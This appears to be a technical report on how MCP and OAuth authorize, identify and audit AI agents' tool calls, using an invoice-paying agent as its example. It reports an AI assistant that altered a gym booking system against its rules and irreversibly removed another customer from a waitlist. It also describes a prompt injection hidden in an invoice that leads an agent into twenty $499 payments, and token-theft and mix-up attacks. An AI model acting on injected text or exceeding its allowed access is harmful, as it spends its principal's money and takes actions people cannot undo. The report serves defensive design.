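# Standards for authorizing and auditing the actions of AI agents

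## What must be checked and recorded when an AI agent uses a tool?

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to choose and carry out actions with limited step-by-step human direction. The model only produces text, so to read a mailbox, query a database or send a payment, the agent makes a tool call, which is a structured request for an outside program to do something. Several bodies are now writing common rules for which calls a service should allow, how an agent proves who it is and whom it acts for, and what record it leaves.

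Much of this work builds on the Model Context Protocol (MCP) and OAuth. MCP is an open protocol that AI applications use to reach tools and data on a server. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced it in November 2024, and by May 2026 it was the de facto standard for connecting AI services, according to *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), guidance from the US National Security Agency (NSA). OAuth, which is older, is the family of standards that lets users authorize an application to act at a service without giving the application their password.

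Suppose a company's agent reads supplier invoices that arrive by email. It may pay an invoice of up to $500 if the supplier is on an approved list. The company is the principal, the person or organization on whose behalf an agent acts. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six agencies from five countries wrote together, warns about a similar case, in which a procurement agent has access to email and financial systems. The agencies advise organizations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Whether a $420 payment counts as low-risk depends mostly on whether the $500 limit is reliably enforced.

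### One payment, step by step

The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) defines the host as the application that a person uses. The host manages the conversation with the model and creates a separate client for each server. Each client is a connector that communicates only with its own server. The invoice agent, for example, has one client for a mail server and another for a payment server. The host does not share the full conversation with the servers, and no server can inspect another.

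Suppose an accounts manager types "pay this week's invoices". Each client has already asked its server for a list of tools, which the server may limit to those the caller has permission to use. The model receives the request and the lists, and picks the mail tool. The mail client sends that call, and the server returns the text of a $420 invoice, which is added to the conversation. The model then picks a payment tool and fills in a payee, an amount and an invoice number. This is only a proposal until the payment client turns it into a message and sends it, so no money has moved yet. When the payment server receives the message, it makes its own request to the bank and returns the outcome.

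| Point on the path | What the company or service can check | What it can record |
|---|---|---|
| Manager to host | Is this person logged in, and may they start payments? | Who asked, when, and in what words |
| Mail server to model | Did the invoice come from the supplier's known address? Does it contain text aimed at the model? | The message, or a digital fingerprint of it |
| Model to client | Do the payee and amount match the invoice? Should the manager confirm? | The proposed call and the manager's answer |
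| Client to payment server | May this agent send this call at all? A gateway, an intermediary that can refuse calls, would sit here | The call as sent, and any refusal |
| Inside the payment server | Does the agent's credential cover payments? Is the supplier on the list, and the amount within $500? | Whose authority the server relied on, and which rule it applied |
| Payment server to bank | Does the account's own limit allow the transfer? | The bank's reference number |
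| Result back to model | Does the outcome match the request? | Success, failure or an unclear state |

The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) requires servers to validate inputs, control access, limit the rate of calls and sanitize outputs (MUST). Most of the client-side protections for users are only recommended (SHOULD). These include letting a human deny a call, asking the user to confirm sensitive operations, and showing the tool's inputs before the call is sent. The specification also recommends that clients log tool use for audit, but it does not list logging among the servers' duties.

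A tool call contains little information. The sample message in the MCP specification has little beyond the tool's name and arguments. For brevity, it omits the protocol version and some data about the client software, which a real call must also carry. None of this shows the user's request or the email that led to the call. The payment server can therefore record that the agent paid $420 to a certain supplier, but only the host can connect the payment to the invoice. The NSA found that many MCP implementations keep no log or record only minimal operational data, and it asks for a traceable sequence of actions across sessions. In a procurement scenario described by the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, an attacker works through the agent's trusted identity, so the logs look legitimate and the company notices late. Even a complete log can therefore mislead its reader, and it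 is harder still to produce a log that an outsider has reason to believe.

### Tokens and what they can limit

Authentication establishes who or what is making a request, and authorization determines whether to allow it. A payment server can authenticate the invoice agent and still have to refuse its request to pay $900, because the agent isn't authorized to make that payment.

OAuth addresses a problem that predates agents. As Hardt (2012), in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*, explains, a user who gives an application her password gives it everything the password opens. She can shut that application out only by changing the password, which shuts out every other application too. OAuth replaces the password with a separate credential and divides the work among four roles:

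- The resource owner can grant access. Here it is the company, through an employee with control of the account.
- The client is the application that wants access. In the invoice case this is the agent's MCP client.
- The resource server holds whatever needs protecting, in this case the payment server.
- The authorization server authenticates the owner, obtains approval and issues access tokens. The company's login system might do this.

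In the usual flow, the client sends the employee's browser to the authorization server, where she logs in and approves the request. The client receives a code and exchanges it for an access token, a time-limited credential that it sends with each request. The resource server validates the token each time and never needs the password. Hardt gives the example of a user who lets a printing service fetch her pictures from a photo-sharing site.

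A token has a scope, a label that names a class of permitted actions, such as payments:create. It can also have an audience, the service the authorization server issued it for. Only that service should accept the token, so the payment server should reject one issued for the mail server. The scope payments:create doesn't specify a payee or an amount, so the $500 limit and the supplier list must be set elsewhere, most naturally in the payment server's own rules. More generally, Ibrahim and Li (2026) write in *Overlaying Governance* that a scope captures approval for a predefined kind of action, while the resource server still makes the real authorization decision.

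Most tokens are bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them. The NSA noted in May 2026 that MCP servers rely on them. A sender-constrained token works only for a party that proves it holds a particular key. *OAuth DPoP* (Fett, 2023) describes one way to build this. The client holds a pair of keys, one private and one public, and attaches proof to its request that it has the private one. The authorization server ties the token to the public key, and every service that later receives the token can verify the match. A thief who copies only the token cannot use it. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the OAuth standards, discusses sender constraints and audience restrictions together in its security guidance as protections against the misuse of stolen tokens. Neither helps when the rightful agent, with the right key, sends the wrong payment.

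### A check the agent cannot skip

The principle behind per-call checks comes from *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), written for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. The study describes a reference monitor, a mechanism that compares every access by a program with a list of what that program's user may do. The monitor must be tamper-proof, run on every access, and be small enough to analyse and test completely.

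Anderson tested GCOS III, a commercial operating system of the day, against the conditions. Much of it ran with the memory checks suspended, which broke the second condition. Treating the whole operating system as the monitor did not solve the problem, because nobody could verify 200,000 to 300,000 instructions. The US government's catalogue of security controls, as reproduced in CSF Tools' *Reference Monitor*, still has a control that repeats the conditions almost word for word. None of the catalogue's baselines, its default sets of controls, includes that control.

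An AI model falls far short of the conditions, because nobody can test one completely and text that it reads can change what it does. The agent may not follow an instruction never to pay more than $500, so that instruction should not count as a control. A short piece of code in the payment server that compares each payment with the limit could qualify, if the agent has no other way to reach the bank.

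The second condition is the easiest for a system to stop meeting. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical support agent whose permissions the system checks only once, at start-up. After an attacker compromises one of the agent's components, the agent keeps using the stored approvals for functions that should have required a fresh check.

Anderson acknowledged that the concept assumes something else has authenticated every user and takes the list of permissions as given. A payment that the list allows will therefore go through, whatever prompted it.

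### When the agent misuses its own authority

Norm Hardy, who had worked at the computer time-sharing company Tymshare, described the classic case in *The Confused Deputy* in 1988. The company's compiler had permission to write files in its own directory because it kept usage statistics there. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

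The user had no right to access that file, yet the access check worked as designed. Hardy attributed the fault to the compiler having two sources of authority, its own permission and the user's, and no way to state which one it was using for which file. Security engineers call a program in this position a confused deputy.

Agents are open to a version of this through prompt injection, in which an agent mistakes text it reads for instructions. Suppose an invoice carries a line in white type stating that the supplier has split its bill into twenty parts, each for $499 and due today. The sender cannot draw on the company's account, so the attack relies on the agent's access to it. If the agent makes the payments, the company loses up to $9,980. The scopes and token checks described above would not catch this, because every payment goes to a listed supplier, stays under the limit and carries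 a valid token. A dishonest supplier could carry out the attack directly, while an outsider would first have to get an account onto the list. A limit on the number of payments would help, and so would a rule that each invoice must match an order.

Hardy's compiler handled a file name as its programmers had planned, whereas injected text changes which action the model picks, so the parallel is imperfect. His remedy is still relevant to agents. He proposed capabilities, references that identify a thing and carry the permission to use it. The user would pass the compiler a capability for the output file, and without one for the billing file, she could not direct anything there. In the invoice example, the manager would give the agent authority to pay particular bills instead of a standing power to pay any bill under $500. An email could not widen that authority, but the manager would again be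 doing part of the work the company bought the agent to do.

A server may give the model an identifier for stored state, such as a shopping basket. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) guidance treats that identifier as a name and not a capability, and tells servers that authenticate their callers to check authorization again on every call. This check stops a stranger who guesses the identifier, but not an authorized agent that someone has misled.

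### Where agents strain OAuth's assumptions

In OAuth's standard case, a person at a browser connects one application to one service. The invoice agent may run when nobody is present, on a bill that did not exist when somebody approved its access. Since 2012, OAuth has let applications get access while the user is absent. Hardt describes how a refresh token lets a client obtain new access tokens without asking the user again, and how client credentials let an application get a token under an arrangement made beforehand. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, an article for the industry's Agentic AI Foundation, adds that companies have run background jobs on delegated access for many years. But the company loses knowledge of the particular case, because whoever approved payments as a class never saw this bill.

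Chains of delegation are a more serious difficulty. In *AI Identity*, Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) judge that OAuth handles one hop of delegation well but lacks a way to link several. Even the simple invoice agent involves a second hop, because the payment server calls the bank with its own credential, and the bank may never learn that an agent took part. The chain grows longer when agents hand tasks to other agents. In Ibrahim and Li's example, a coding agent passes work to a ticketing agent on a developer's behalf. This would require several nested tokens, and nobody can change a token's contents after it is issued.

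Otsuka and colleagues observe that a credential can verify what an agent is without guaranteeing what it will do. A user who connects a printing service has a fair idea of what it will do with her photos, because programmers settled that in advance. An AI agent's actions can be harder to predict. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) drew attention to news reports of an AI assistant that was asked to book gym classes and changed the booking system to reserve them earlier than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not reverse the removal.

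Otsuka and colleagues conclude from this that identity systems for agents need to be designed from first principles. Tabata thinks established OAuth practice mostly carries over, and seems closer to right about the single invoice agent. If a server enforces scopes, an agent whose token lacks a payment scope can't pay there, however unpredictable the model is. Unpredictability within the limits is a reason to tighten them and check every call. Otsuka and colleagues have the better argument when authority passes through many parties.

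### Drafts, standards and specifications

The documents behind these rules differ in standing. Anyone may submit an individual Internet-Draft to the IETF, but it expires after about six months and is not a standard. If an IETF working group adopts the draft, it becomes a working-group draft, which the group can still rewrite or drop. An RFC is a finished, numbered publication, though some RFCs are standards and others are only informational. MCP is an industry specification that the Model Context Protocol (2026) project changes through its own proposal process, outside the IETF. MCP's authorization rules build on OAuth 2.1, but *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2026) was still a working-group draft under revision in September 2026, with a target of December for submitting it for approval.

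## How does the Model Context Protocol authorize a tool call?

The 28 July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) assigns OAuth's roles as in the invoice example, with the payment server as resource server and the agent's connector as client. MCP leaves the inner workings of the authorization server to whoever runs it. Suppose the payment server makes payments and keeps a ledger of invoices, and the payment company also runs an authorization server. The accounts manager has just connected the agent to the payment server, and the agent needs to look up an invoice.

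The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorization optional, and only recommends that servers offering it over HTTP, the protocol of the web, follow the specification. Local servers should not follow it. They run on the user's own machine, exchange messages with the client over STDIO (the standard input and output channels between programs), and take credentials from their environment, often a key stored there in advance. With a local payment server, none of the checks below would take place. Whoever stored the key made the decision about access, and the key may give access to the whole account.

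### Finding the authorization server

The client starts by calling the payment server without a token, and the server refuses. In shortened form, with invented addresses, the exchange looks like this:

```http
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Host: pay.example

HTTP/1.1 401 Unauthorized
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer
  resource_metadata="https://pay.example/.well-known/oauth-protected-resource/mcp",
  scope="invoices:read"
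```

The server rejects a request that has no valid token with a 401 status. A header in the response gives the client the address of a metadata document and the scope that the request needs. A client that asks only for that scope limits what a thief could do with the resulting token.

If the header names no scope, the client requests every scope on the server's published list. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* defends this fallback, arguing that a general-purpose client rarely knows enough about a server to choose scopes, and that the user and the authorization server can still narrow the request. But the same document lists publishing every possible scope as a common mistake. If an operator does this and also omits the scope from the 401 response, the client will request every possible scope, and a busy user may well approve the request.

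The client then fetches the document, which OAuth calls protected resource metadata:

```http
GET /.well-known/oauth-protected-resource/mcp HTTP/1.1
Host: pay.example

HTTP/1.1 200 OK
{
  "resource": "https://pay.example/mcp",
  "authorization_servers": ["https://login.example"],
  "scopes_supported": ["invoices:read"]
}
```

The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Server Discovery* (2026) requires the document to list at least one authorization server. If it lists several, the client chooses one. The manager therefore doesn't have to look up a login address, but the list offers little protection by itself because whoever runs the tool server writes the document.

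Relying on a tool server's metadata also exposes the client to server-side request forgery. If an agent runs in a data centre and connects to a malicious tool server, that server can put an internal address in its metadata, such as the one where cloud machines collect their credentials. The client fetches the address, and its later error messages may reveal the contents to the attacker. The Model Context Protocol calls for clients that run on servers to address this risk. It recommends that they require encrypted connections, block private network addresses and apply the same checks to redirects.

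Next the client asks the authorization server to describe itself:

```http
GET /.well-known/oauth-authorization-server HTTP/1.1
Host: login.example

HTTP/1.1 200 OK
{
  "issuer": "https://login.example",
  "authorization_endpoint": "https://login.example/authorize",
  "token_endpoint": "https://login.example/token",
  "code_challenge_methods_supported": ["S256"],
  "client_id_metadata_document_supported": true,
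  "authorization_response_iss_parameter_supported": true
}
```

The issuer is the authorization server's formal name. The client must check that the issuer in the metadata document is identical to the name it used to build the document's address, and discard the document if they differ. Without this check, an attacker's server could publish metadata under a legitimate server's name, making a later check that relies on the name ineffective.

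### How the client gets an identifier

An authorization server needs to know which application is asking, so that it can show the user a name and send its reply to the right place. A client can obtain an identifier in three ways, and the Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* recommends trying them in this order:

| Method | Where the identifier comes from | When a client uses it | Main drawback |
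|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-registration | Somebody registers the client in advance and supplies its identifier, sometimes with a secret | Whenever such a registration exists | Manual work for each authorization server |
| Client ID Metadata Document | The client's developer publishes a document, and its web address is the identifier | When client and server have no earlier relationship | Does not show which program on a user's machine is asking |
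| Dynamic registration | The client submits its own details and receives an identifier | As a fallback for older authorization servers | Strangers can register under a name of their choice |

The metadata document contains the client's identifier, its name, and the addresses to which the authorization server may send replies. The server fetches the document and checks that the identifier exactly matches the document's URL and that the reply address in the request is one of those listed. An attacker who uses the client's identifier therefore can't have the reply sent to their own website.

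The MCP project has deprecated dynamic registration. GitLab's *Implement Client ID Metadata Documents (CIMD) for MCP Authorization (SEP-991)* describes the problems it caused one operator. Each new client adds a record, so the database grows without limit, and the server has to trust whatever the client submits about itself. A client ID metadata document also contains the client's own claims, but only someone who controls the web domain can publish it there. An authorization server can then accept every domain or only those it trusts. Carleton and Parecki (2025), in *Enable URL-based Client Registration using OAuth Client ID Metadata Documents*, proposed using these documents for clients and servers that have never dealt with each other. The format is still changing. MCP cites version 00 of the IETF draft, which had reached version 02 by July (Parecki and Smith, 2026, *OAuth Client ID Metadata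 Document*).

Control of a domain proves little about a program on the user's own computer. A desktop agent usually receives the reply at a `localhost` address, a port on the same machine. Malware can present the genuine agent's identifier, listen on another port and collect the reply once the user approves. The Model Context Protocol acknowledges that the user would see the genuine agent's name throughout. The authorization server must show the host name of the reply address and should add a warning if that address is local, but a user who expects a desktop agent has no reason to find a local address strange. This case is not rare, since the specification's sample document lists only local addresses.

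A client with credentials from either form of registration must store them under the name of the authorization server that issued them and use them only with that server. Otherwise, an attacker who took over the payment server could change its metadata to point to his own authorization server and capture the secret when the client sends it there. An identifier based on a metadata document is public, so the client can use it with any authorization server.

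Dynamic registration also allows an attack on proxies, which are MCP servers that stand between many clients and one outside service. For example, a proxy might connect agents to an accounting service, which identifies the proxy by a single fixed ID. The manager approves the proxy once, and the accounting service stores a cookie in her browser to record this. An attacker then registers his own client with the proxy, gives his website as the reply address, and emails her a link. When she clicks it, the accounting service detects the cookie and skips its consent screen. The proxy then sends a code to the attacker's site, and he exchanges it for a token that lets him act as the manager.

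The proxy is a confused deputy in Hardy's sense, because it acts for one client using an approval it obtained for another. To prevent this, the Model Context Protocol requires proxies to get the user's consent for each client before sending the user to the outside service. The consent page must show the client's name, the scopes it requests and its redirect URI.

### The login and the token

With an identifier in hand, the client opens the manager's browser at the authorization server. The request looks like this, with line breaks added and the usual encoding left out:

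```http
GET /authorize?response_type=code
  &client_id=https://agent.example/client.json
  &redirect_uri=https://agent.example/callback
  &scope=invoices:read
  &resource=https://pay.example/mcp
  &code_challenge=E9Melhoa2OwvFr...
  &code_challenge_method=S256
  &state=x7Qp2 HTTP/1.1
Host: login.example
```

The code challenge is part of PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange). The client generates a random secret, called the verifier, and at this point sends only its hash, the code challenge, from which the secret cannot feasibly be recovered. To collect the token later, the client must send the verifier itself. A thief who intercepts the authorization code on its way back through the browser cannot exchange it for a token without the verifier. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires clients to use PKCE and to abandon the login if the authorization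 server's metadata does not list support for it. The `state` value, which is recommended but not required, lets the client discard replies to logins it never started.

The `resource` parameter names the tool server that will receive the token. The authorization server can then record that tool server as the token's audience, which stops its operator from reusing the token at another tool server.

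The manager logs in and approves, and her browser carries the reply back to the client:

```http
GET /callback?code=SplxlOBeZQQ...
  &state=x7Qp2
  &iss=https://login.example HTTP/1.1
Host: agent.example
```

The `iss` value names the issuer, and the client compares it with the one it recorded before opening the browser. This blocks a mix-up attack. Suppose the agent also connects to a calendar server run by an attacker who has his own authorization server. The manager begins to log in there, but the attacker's authorization server redirects her browser to the payment company's genuine login page. She approves, and the payment company's server returns a code. The client's record for this login still points to the attacker's server, so without the `iss` check the client would send the code to the attacker.

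With the issuer check, the client detects that the reply came from `login.example` rather than the server on its record, and it stops. PKCE would not help, because the client would send the verifier to the attacker along with the code. The resource parameter would not help either, because the attacker can intercept the request before it reaches the genuine server.

The two names must match character for character, so even an extra slash at the end causes a rejection. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the requirement to compare them is one of the July revision's changes. Authorization servers are advised, but not required, to include the issuer in their replies. If the issuer is missing, the client rejects the reply only if the server declared in its metadata that it would send one. If an honest server neither includes the issuer nor declares that it will, its users are open to the attack.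 According to the Model Context Protocol, a later revision is expected to make the issuer compulsory.

The client now exchanges the code for a token:

```http
POST /token HTTP/1.1
Host: login.example
Content-Type: application/x-www-form-urlencoded

grant_type=authorization_code
&code=SplxlOBeZQQ...
&code_verifier=dBjftJeZ4CVP...
&client_id=https://agent.example/client.json
&resource=https://pay.example/mcp
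```

The authorization server hashes the verifier, compares the result with the earlier challenge and, if they match, returns an access token. It may also return a refresh token, but clients can't assume it will. The specification recommends short lifetimes for access tokens to limit the damage if one is stolen. If a client cannot store a secret securely, the server must also replace its refresh token each time it is used, so that a stolen copy does not stay valid indefinitely.

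### Why a token should work at only one server

The agent can finally make its call:

```http
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Host: pay.example
Authorization: Bearer eyJhbGciOiJIUzI1NiIs...
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: get_invoice
Content-Type: application/json

{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 1, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "get_invoice",
            "arguments": {"number": "INV-1042"}}}
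```

The July revision has no protocol sessions. Each call carries the protocol version and the client's details, which the example above omits. Composio's *The MCP 2026-07-28 Update* shows them in a search request. The token must be in the header, not the address, where logs and browser histories could preserve it. Every request needs a token, even if an earlier call was approved.

As part of validation, the Model Context Protocol requires the payment server to check a token's audience and reject the token unless the server can verify that it is the intended recipient. Suppose the agent also uses a document server, and the same authorization server issues tokens for both. Every call to the document server gives its operator a valid token in the manager's name. If the payment server accepted any token from that issuer, a dishonest operator, or an attacker who broke into the document server,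 could use that token to read the company's invoices.

This protection depends on the authorization server, which the specification does not fully control. Clients must send the resource parameter whether or not the authorization server supports it, and a server that ignores the parameter may issue tokens with no usable audience. The payment server must then confirm in some other way that a token was issued for its use, or reject the token. An operator under pressure to get a product working might skip this check, and an ordinary successful call would not reveal the omission.

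Under the rule against passing tokens on, the payment server must not forward the token it received from the agent when it calls the bank. It has to act as an OAuth client of the bank and obtain a separate token from the bank's authorization server. Forwarding would be simpler, and developers who put an MCP server in front of an existing service may see no harm in it, since the service will check the token anyway.

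The Model Context Protocol gives several reasons against forwarding the agent's token to the bank. If the bank accepts that token, the agent can also use it to call the bank directly, bypassing any payment or rate limit in the payment server. A thief with a stolen token can take data out through a server that forwards tokens without checking them. If several services accept the same token, a break-in at one exposes the rest. Forwarding also makes the records less reliable, because the bank's log may show the wrong party as the source of the request, and the payment server may be unable to tell its clients apart. The first reason matters most for the $500 limit, because the limit fails if the agent can reach the bank another way.

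### Moving from reading to paying

The manager has so far approved only `invoices:read`. When the agent tries to pay the $420 invoice, the payment server responds with a different refusal:

```http
HTTP/1.1 403 Forbidden
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer error="insufficient_scope",
  scope="payments:create",
  resource_metadata="https://pay.example/.well-known/oauth-protected-resource/mcp"
```

This begins step-up authorization. The client adds the new scope to those it has already requested and sends the manager back to the authorization server to approve `invoices:read payments:create`. If she agrees, the client receives a new token and tries the payment again. The Model Context Protocol recommends this for clients that act for a user, with a cap on attempts. A client that acts on its own behalf may give up. If the invoice agent got the 403 at night, with nobody there to approve, it would have to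 give up or wait.

With step-up authorization, an agent that only reads never holds a token that authorizes payments. If somebody steals the token during the reading stage, or injects an instruction to send money, the payment server rejects the call and the manager gets an unexpected request for approval, which she could take as a warning.

However, a scope doesn't specify a payee or amount, so the manager approves payments in general, even if she has only the $420 bill in mind. The screen would also look the same if an injected instruction had prompted the request.

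Scopes also accumulate, because clients keep the old ones when they request new ones to avoid losing permissions the agent needs for other work. After the first payment, the agent goes back to reading invoices with a token that still authorizes payments. An authorization server may issue fewer scopes than a client requests, but the specification has no step that narrows the token after a task ends. Short token lifetimes don't solve this if a refresh token renews the same permissions.

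The Model Context Protocol lets a server use a call's arguments to determine which scopes the call needs, so the payment server could require a step-up to `payments:large` for any payment above $500. A person would then be involved in deciding on the first such payment, but perhaps not the second, because the token would already include the new scope.

Each server defines its own scopes, and MCP has no common vocabulary for them. One server's `payments:create` may only allow drafts that a person must release, while another's moves money immediately. A company that connects its agents to twenty servers has to learn what the scopes mean on each one. The Model Context Protocol lists silently changing what a scope means among the common mistakes, along with relying on a token's scopes without further authorization logic in the server. Nothing in the message format would reveal either mistake.

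### When the employer gives the approval

In this process, the individual user decides what to connect. The Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* (2026), an announcement of 18 June, explains why this works badly in companies. Every employee has to authorize every server separately, and an employee may connect a personal account to a work tool. Security staff cannot enforce one policy or see a single record of who approved what. To address these problems, the project offers an optional extension, also called Enterprise-Managed Authorization, which it declared stable that day.

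The extension moves the decision to the company's identity provider, the system through which employees sign in to their work applications. It relies on a signed statement called an Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant, or ID-JAG. A JWT, or JSON Web Token, is a common format for signed data. *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026), an IETF working-group draft, defines the ID-JAG. The draft's May version sets out the flow, which would run as follows in the invoice case.

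The manager signs in to the agent's host application through the identity provider, as she would for email. The client receives an ID token, which shows who signed in but does not give access to the payment server. It sends this token back to the identity provider and asks for a grant:

```http
POST /token HTTP/1.1
Host: idp.example

grant_type=urn:ietf:params:oauth:grant-type:token-exchange
&scope=invoices:read
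&resource=https://pay.example/mcp
&audience=https://login.example
&requested_token_type=urn:ietf:params:oauth:token-type:id-jag
&subject_token_type=urn:ietf:params:oauth:token-type:id_token
&subject_token=eyJraWQiOiJz...
```

The identity provider checks that the ID token belongs to this client, so one application can't use another's login. It then applies the rules that the company's administrators have set, for instance that only the finance group may reach the payment server. It can refuse, or grant fewer scopes than the client asked for. If it agrees, it signs a grant with contents like these:

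```json
{
  "iss": "https://idp.example",
  "sub": "U0194",
  "aud": "https://login.example",
  "client_id": "invoice-agent",
  "resource": "https://pay.example/mcp",
  "scope": "invoices:read",
  "jti": "9e43f81b",
  "iat": 1796460000,
  "exp": 1796460300
}
```

The fields identify the identity provider, the employee, the authorization server that should accept the grant, and the client that may use it. They also give the resource and scope, a unique number, and the times of issue and expiry, here five minutes apart. The client presents the grant to the payment company's authorization server:

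```http
POST /token HTTP/1.1
Host: login.example

grant_type=urn:ietf:params:oauth:grant-type:jwt-bearer
&assertion=eyJhbGciOiJSUzI1NiIs...
&client_id=invoice-agent
&client_secret=...
```

That server verifies the grant's signature and expiry, confirms that the grant names it as the audience, and checks that the client named in the grant is the one making the request. A thief who copies only the grant can't redeem it, because he lacks the client's credentials. The server also applies its own policy and may narrow the scopes further. It then issues an ordinary access token, which the agent uses as before. Atlassian, which has built this flow for its own products, keeps control of its tokens and lets the identity provider decide only whether to allow the connection.

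The MCP project's Python toolkit is stricter than the draft in places. The Model Context Protocol's *Identity assertion* explains that an administrator has to register the client beforehand and configure the authorization server's name. The client never gets the login address from the tool server, because a compromised server could send it to an attacker, who would collect both the grant and the client's secret. The toolkit's sample authorization server also accepts each grant only once, whereas Parecki and colleagues let a client resubmit an unexpired grant when its access token runs out. A client that relied on resubmitting grants would fail against the sample server, although it could recover by requesting a new one. Such small differences matter because the identity provider, the client and the authorization server must all work together before anybody benefits, as noted in the charter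 of a group that the Model Context Protocol set up to find these gaps.

The employer gains one place to set policy and one record of the decisions. New staff get the tools for their role at first login, and when somebody leaves, the company can cut off access in one step. The Model Context Protocol's documentation page, *Enterprise-Managed Authorization*, describes this removal as immediate, which is true only of new grants. A token already in use can keep working until it expires or the authorization server revokes it, because the payment server does not check each call with the identity provider. The toolkit's sample tokens last five minutes. In the IETF draft's example, the access token lasts 24 hours, so a dismissed employee's agent could keep making payments for up to a day. Both documents advise authorization servers not to issue refresh tokens in this flow, so once the grant has expired,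 the client has to get a new grant from the identity provider before it can renew its access.

With the extension, individual users no longer decide whether to connect. Anthropic's *Centrally manage authorization for MCP connectors* describes the earlier process, in which administrators enabled a connector and each user then authorized it. Now a user inherits the connection from her groups and roles. She sees no consent screen for the payment server, does not choose which account to use, and cannot decline a scope there. The protocol's stated benefit is relief from repeated prompts, and people who face dozens of them probably do approve many without reading. But an employee who would never have connected her agent to the payment server may now have it connected by default, and an attacker can then try to use that connection through an injected instruction.

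The change also affects how an agent moves from reading invoices to paying them. When a client built with the Python toolkit receives a 403 for insufficient scope, it requests a new grant and exchanges it for a token without opening a browser. Whether that token covers payments depends on the scopes the identity provider puts in the grant. If company policy allows the payment scopes, the agent can start paying invoices without new approval from the manager. A prompt in the client before each payment could give the manager that choice again, but the extension does not require one.

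## How can a service tell which agent is calling?

The token in a payment request identifies the client and the employee who approved its access. The client identifier in the earlier example, `https://agent.example/client.json`, belongs to a software product, so every customer's copy presents the same one. If the accounts manager runs two copies of the invoice agent and one starts paying the wrong suppliers, the payment server can't tell from these two identifiers which copy sent a request.

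People use "agent identity" for at least five things, which answer different questions:

| What the identity names | In the invoice case | What a service could use it for |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The AI model that picks the tool calls | Tracing a type of mistake to a model version |
| Software product | The invoice agent as its vendor publishes it | Showing a name on the consent screen |
| Running instance | The copy that started at 9:02 this morning | Stopping one copy without stopping the others |
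| Operator | The company or platform that runs the agent | Finding someone who can fix a fault |
| Principal | The company whose money the agent spends | Deciding whose authority applies |

Agents, models, configurations and processes do not correspond one to one. Otsuka and colleagues point out that two deployments of the same model share a model identity even if they behave differently, and that one configuration may run as thousands of processes at once. A single agent can also use several models. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, note that this is already common, and that it complicates the first question a court would ask after an accident, namely which AI caused it.

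Sub-agents are especially hard to identify. Suppose the invoice agent creates one to check a single supplier's bank details. It runs on a cheaper model for thirty seconds and then disappears. It has the same operator and principal as its parent, but the model is different and the instance is new. If it borrows its parent's credential, the payment server will record the parent as the caller. According to the IETF minutes, Karthik Rampalli described this problem at a July 2026 meeting, where he said that every request seems to the receiving service to come from the agent in charge. The IETF's engineers were still discussing the matter in November. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reports from that meeting that engineers have not always been precise about whether an OAuth client identifier refers to a piece of software or to one running instance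 of it.

### Treating an agent as a workload

A workload is a running piece of software, such as a server process, and companies have had to identify workloads for years. Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, argue that an agent is a workload too. In this Internet-Draft, they explain how to combine existing protocols into what they call an Agent Identity Management System (AIMS), without defining any new ones. By 9 September 2026, the IETF's working group on Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments (WIMSE) had adopted the draft under the name draft-ietf-wimse-aims.

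AIMS has several layers, and the upper ones depend on the lower ones. An agent has an identifier and a credential that proves the identifier is its own. A provisioning service issues and renews the credential, the agent authenticates with it, and OAuth handles authorization. Monitoring can reduce or end access when circumstances change. The company sets a policy for all of this and checks compliance by comparing the agent's recorded behaviour with the policy.

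A WIMSE identifier is an address that names one workload within a trust domain, which is a group of systems under common security control. The most established version comes from SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone. The invoice agent's identifier might be `spiffe://company.example/finance/invoice-agent-7f3d`. Every agent must have exactly one identifier, so the sub-agent would need its own. But if the sub-agent runs inside its parent's process, the provisioning service may detect only one workload.

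Anyone can copy an identifier, so the agent also needs a credential that ties it to a key. In shortened form, a WIMSE Workload Identity Token might contain:

```json
{
  "sub": "spiffe://company.example/finance/invoice-agent-7f3d",
  "exp": 1796460300,
  "cnf": {"jwk": {"kty": "EC", "crv": "P-256", "x": "...", "y": "..."}}
}
```

The `cnf` field holds a public key, and the agent keeps the private one. Before issuing the token, the provisioning service can check the agent's software or the machine it runs on, or simply accept its operator's word. The draft requires no particular check, so two tokens that look alike may rest on very different evidence. Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) proposes a stricter rule that the credential carry a signature of the agent's current code and model, and that services validate it at every critical operation. This would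 detect changes to the code or model, but not an agent that has read an invoice with hidden instructions, because reading them changes neither.

Kasselman and colleagues call static API keys, the fixed secrets that many services issue to programs, an antipattern for agent identity. A key works for anyone who has it and does not identify who is using it. It also tends to stay in use for a long time because replacing it is troublesome. A credential that expires after five minutes limits the damage from a theft, even if nobody notices the theft. The draft also forbids giving the model access to any credential, so that an injected instruction cannot make the model disclose one, though it could still lead the agent to use one.

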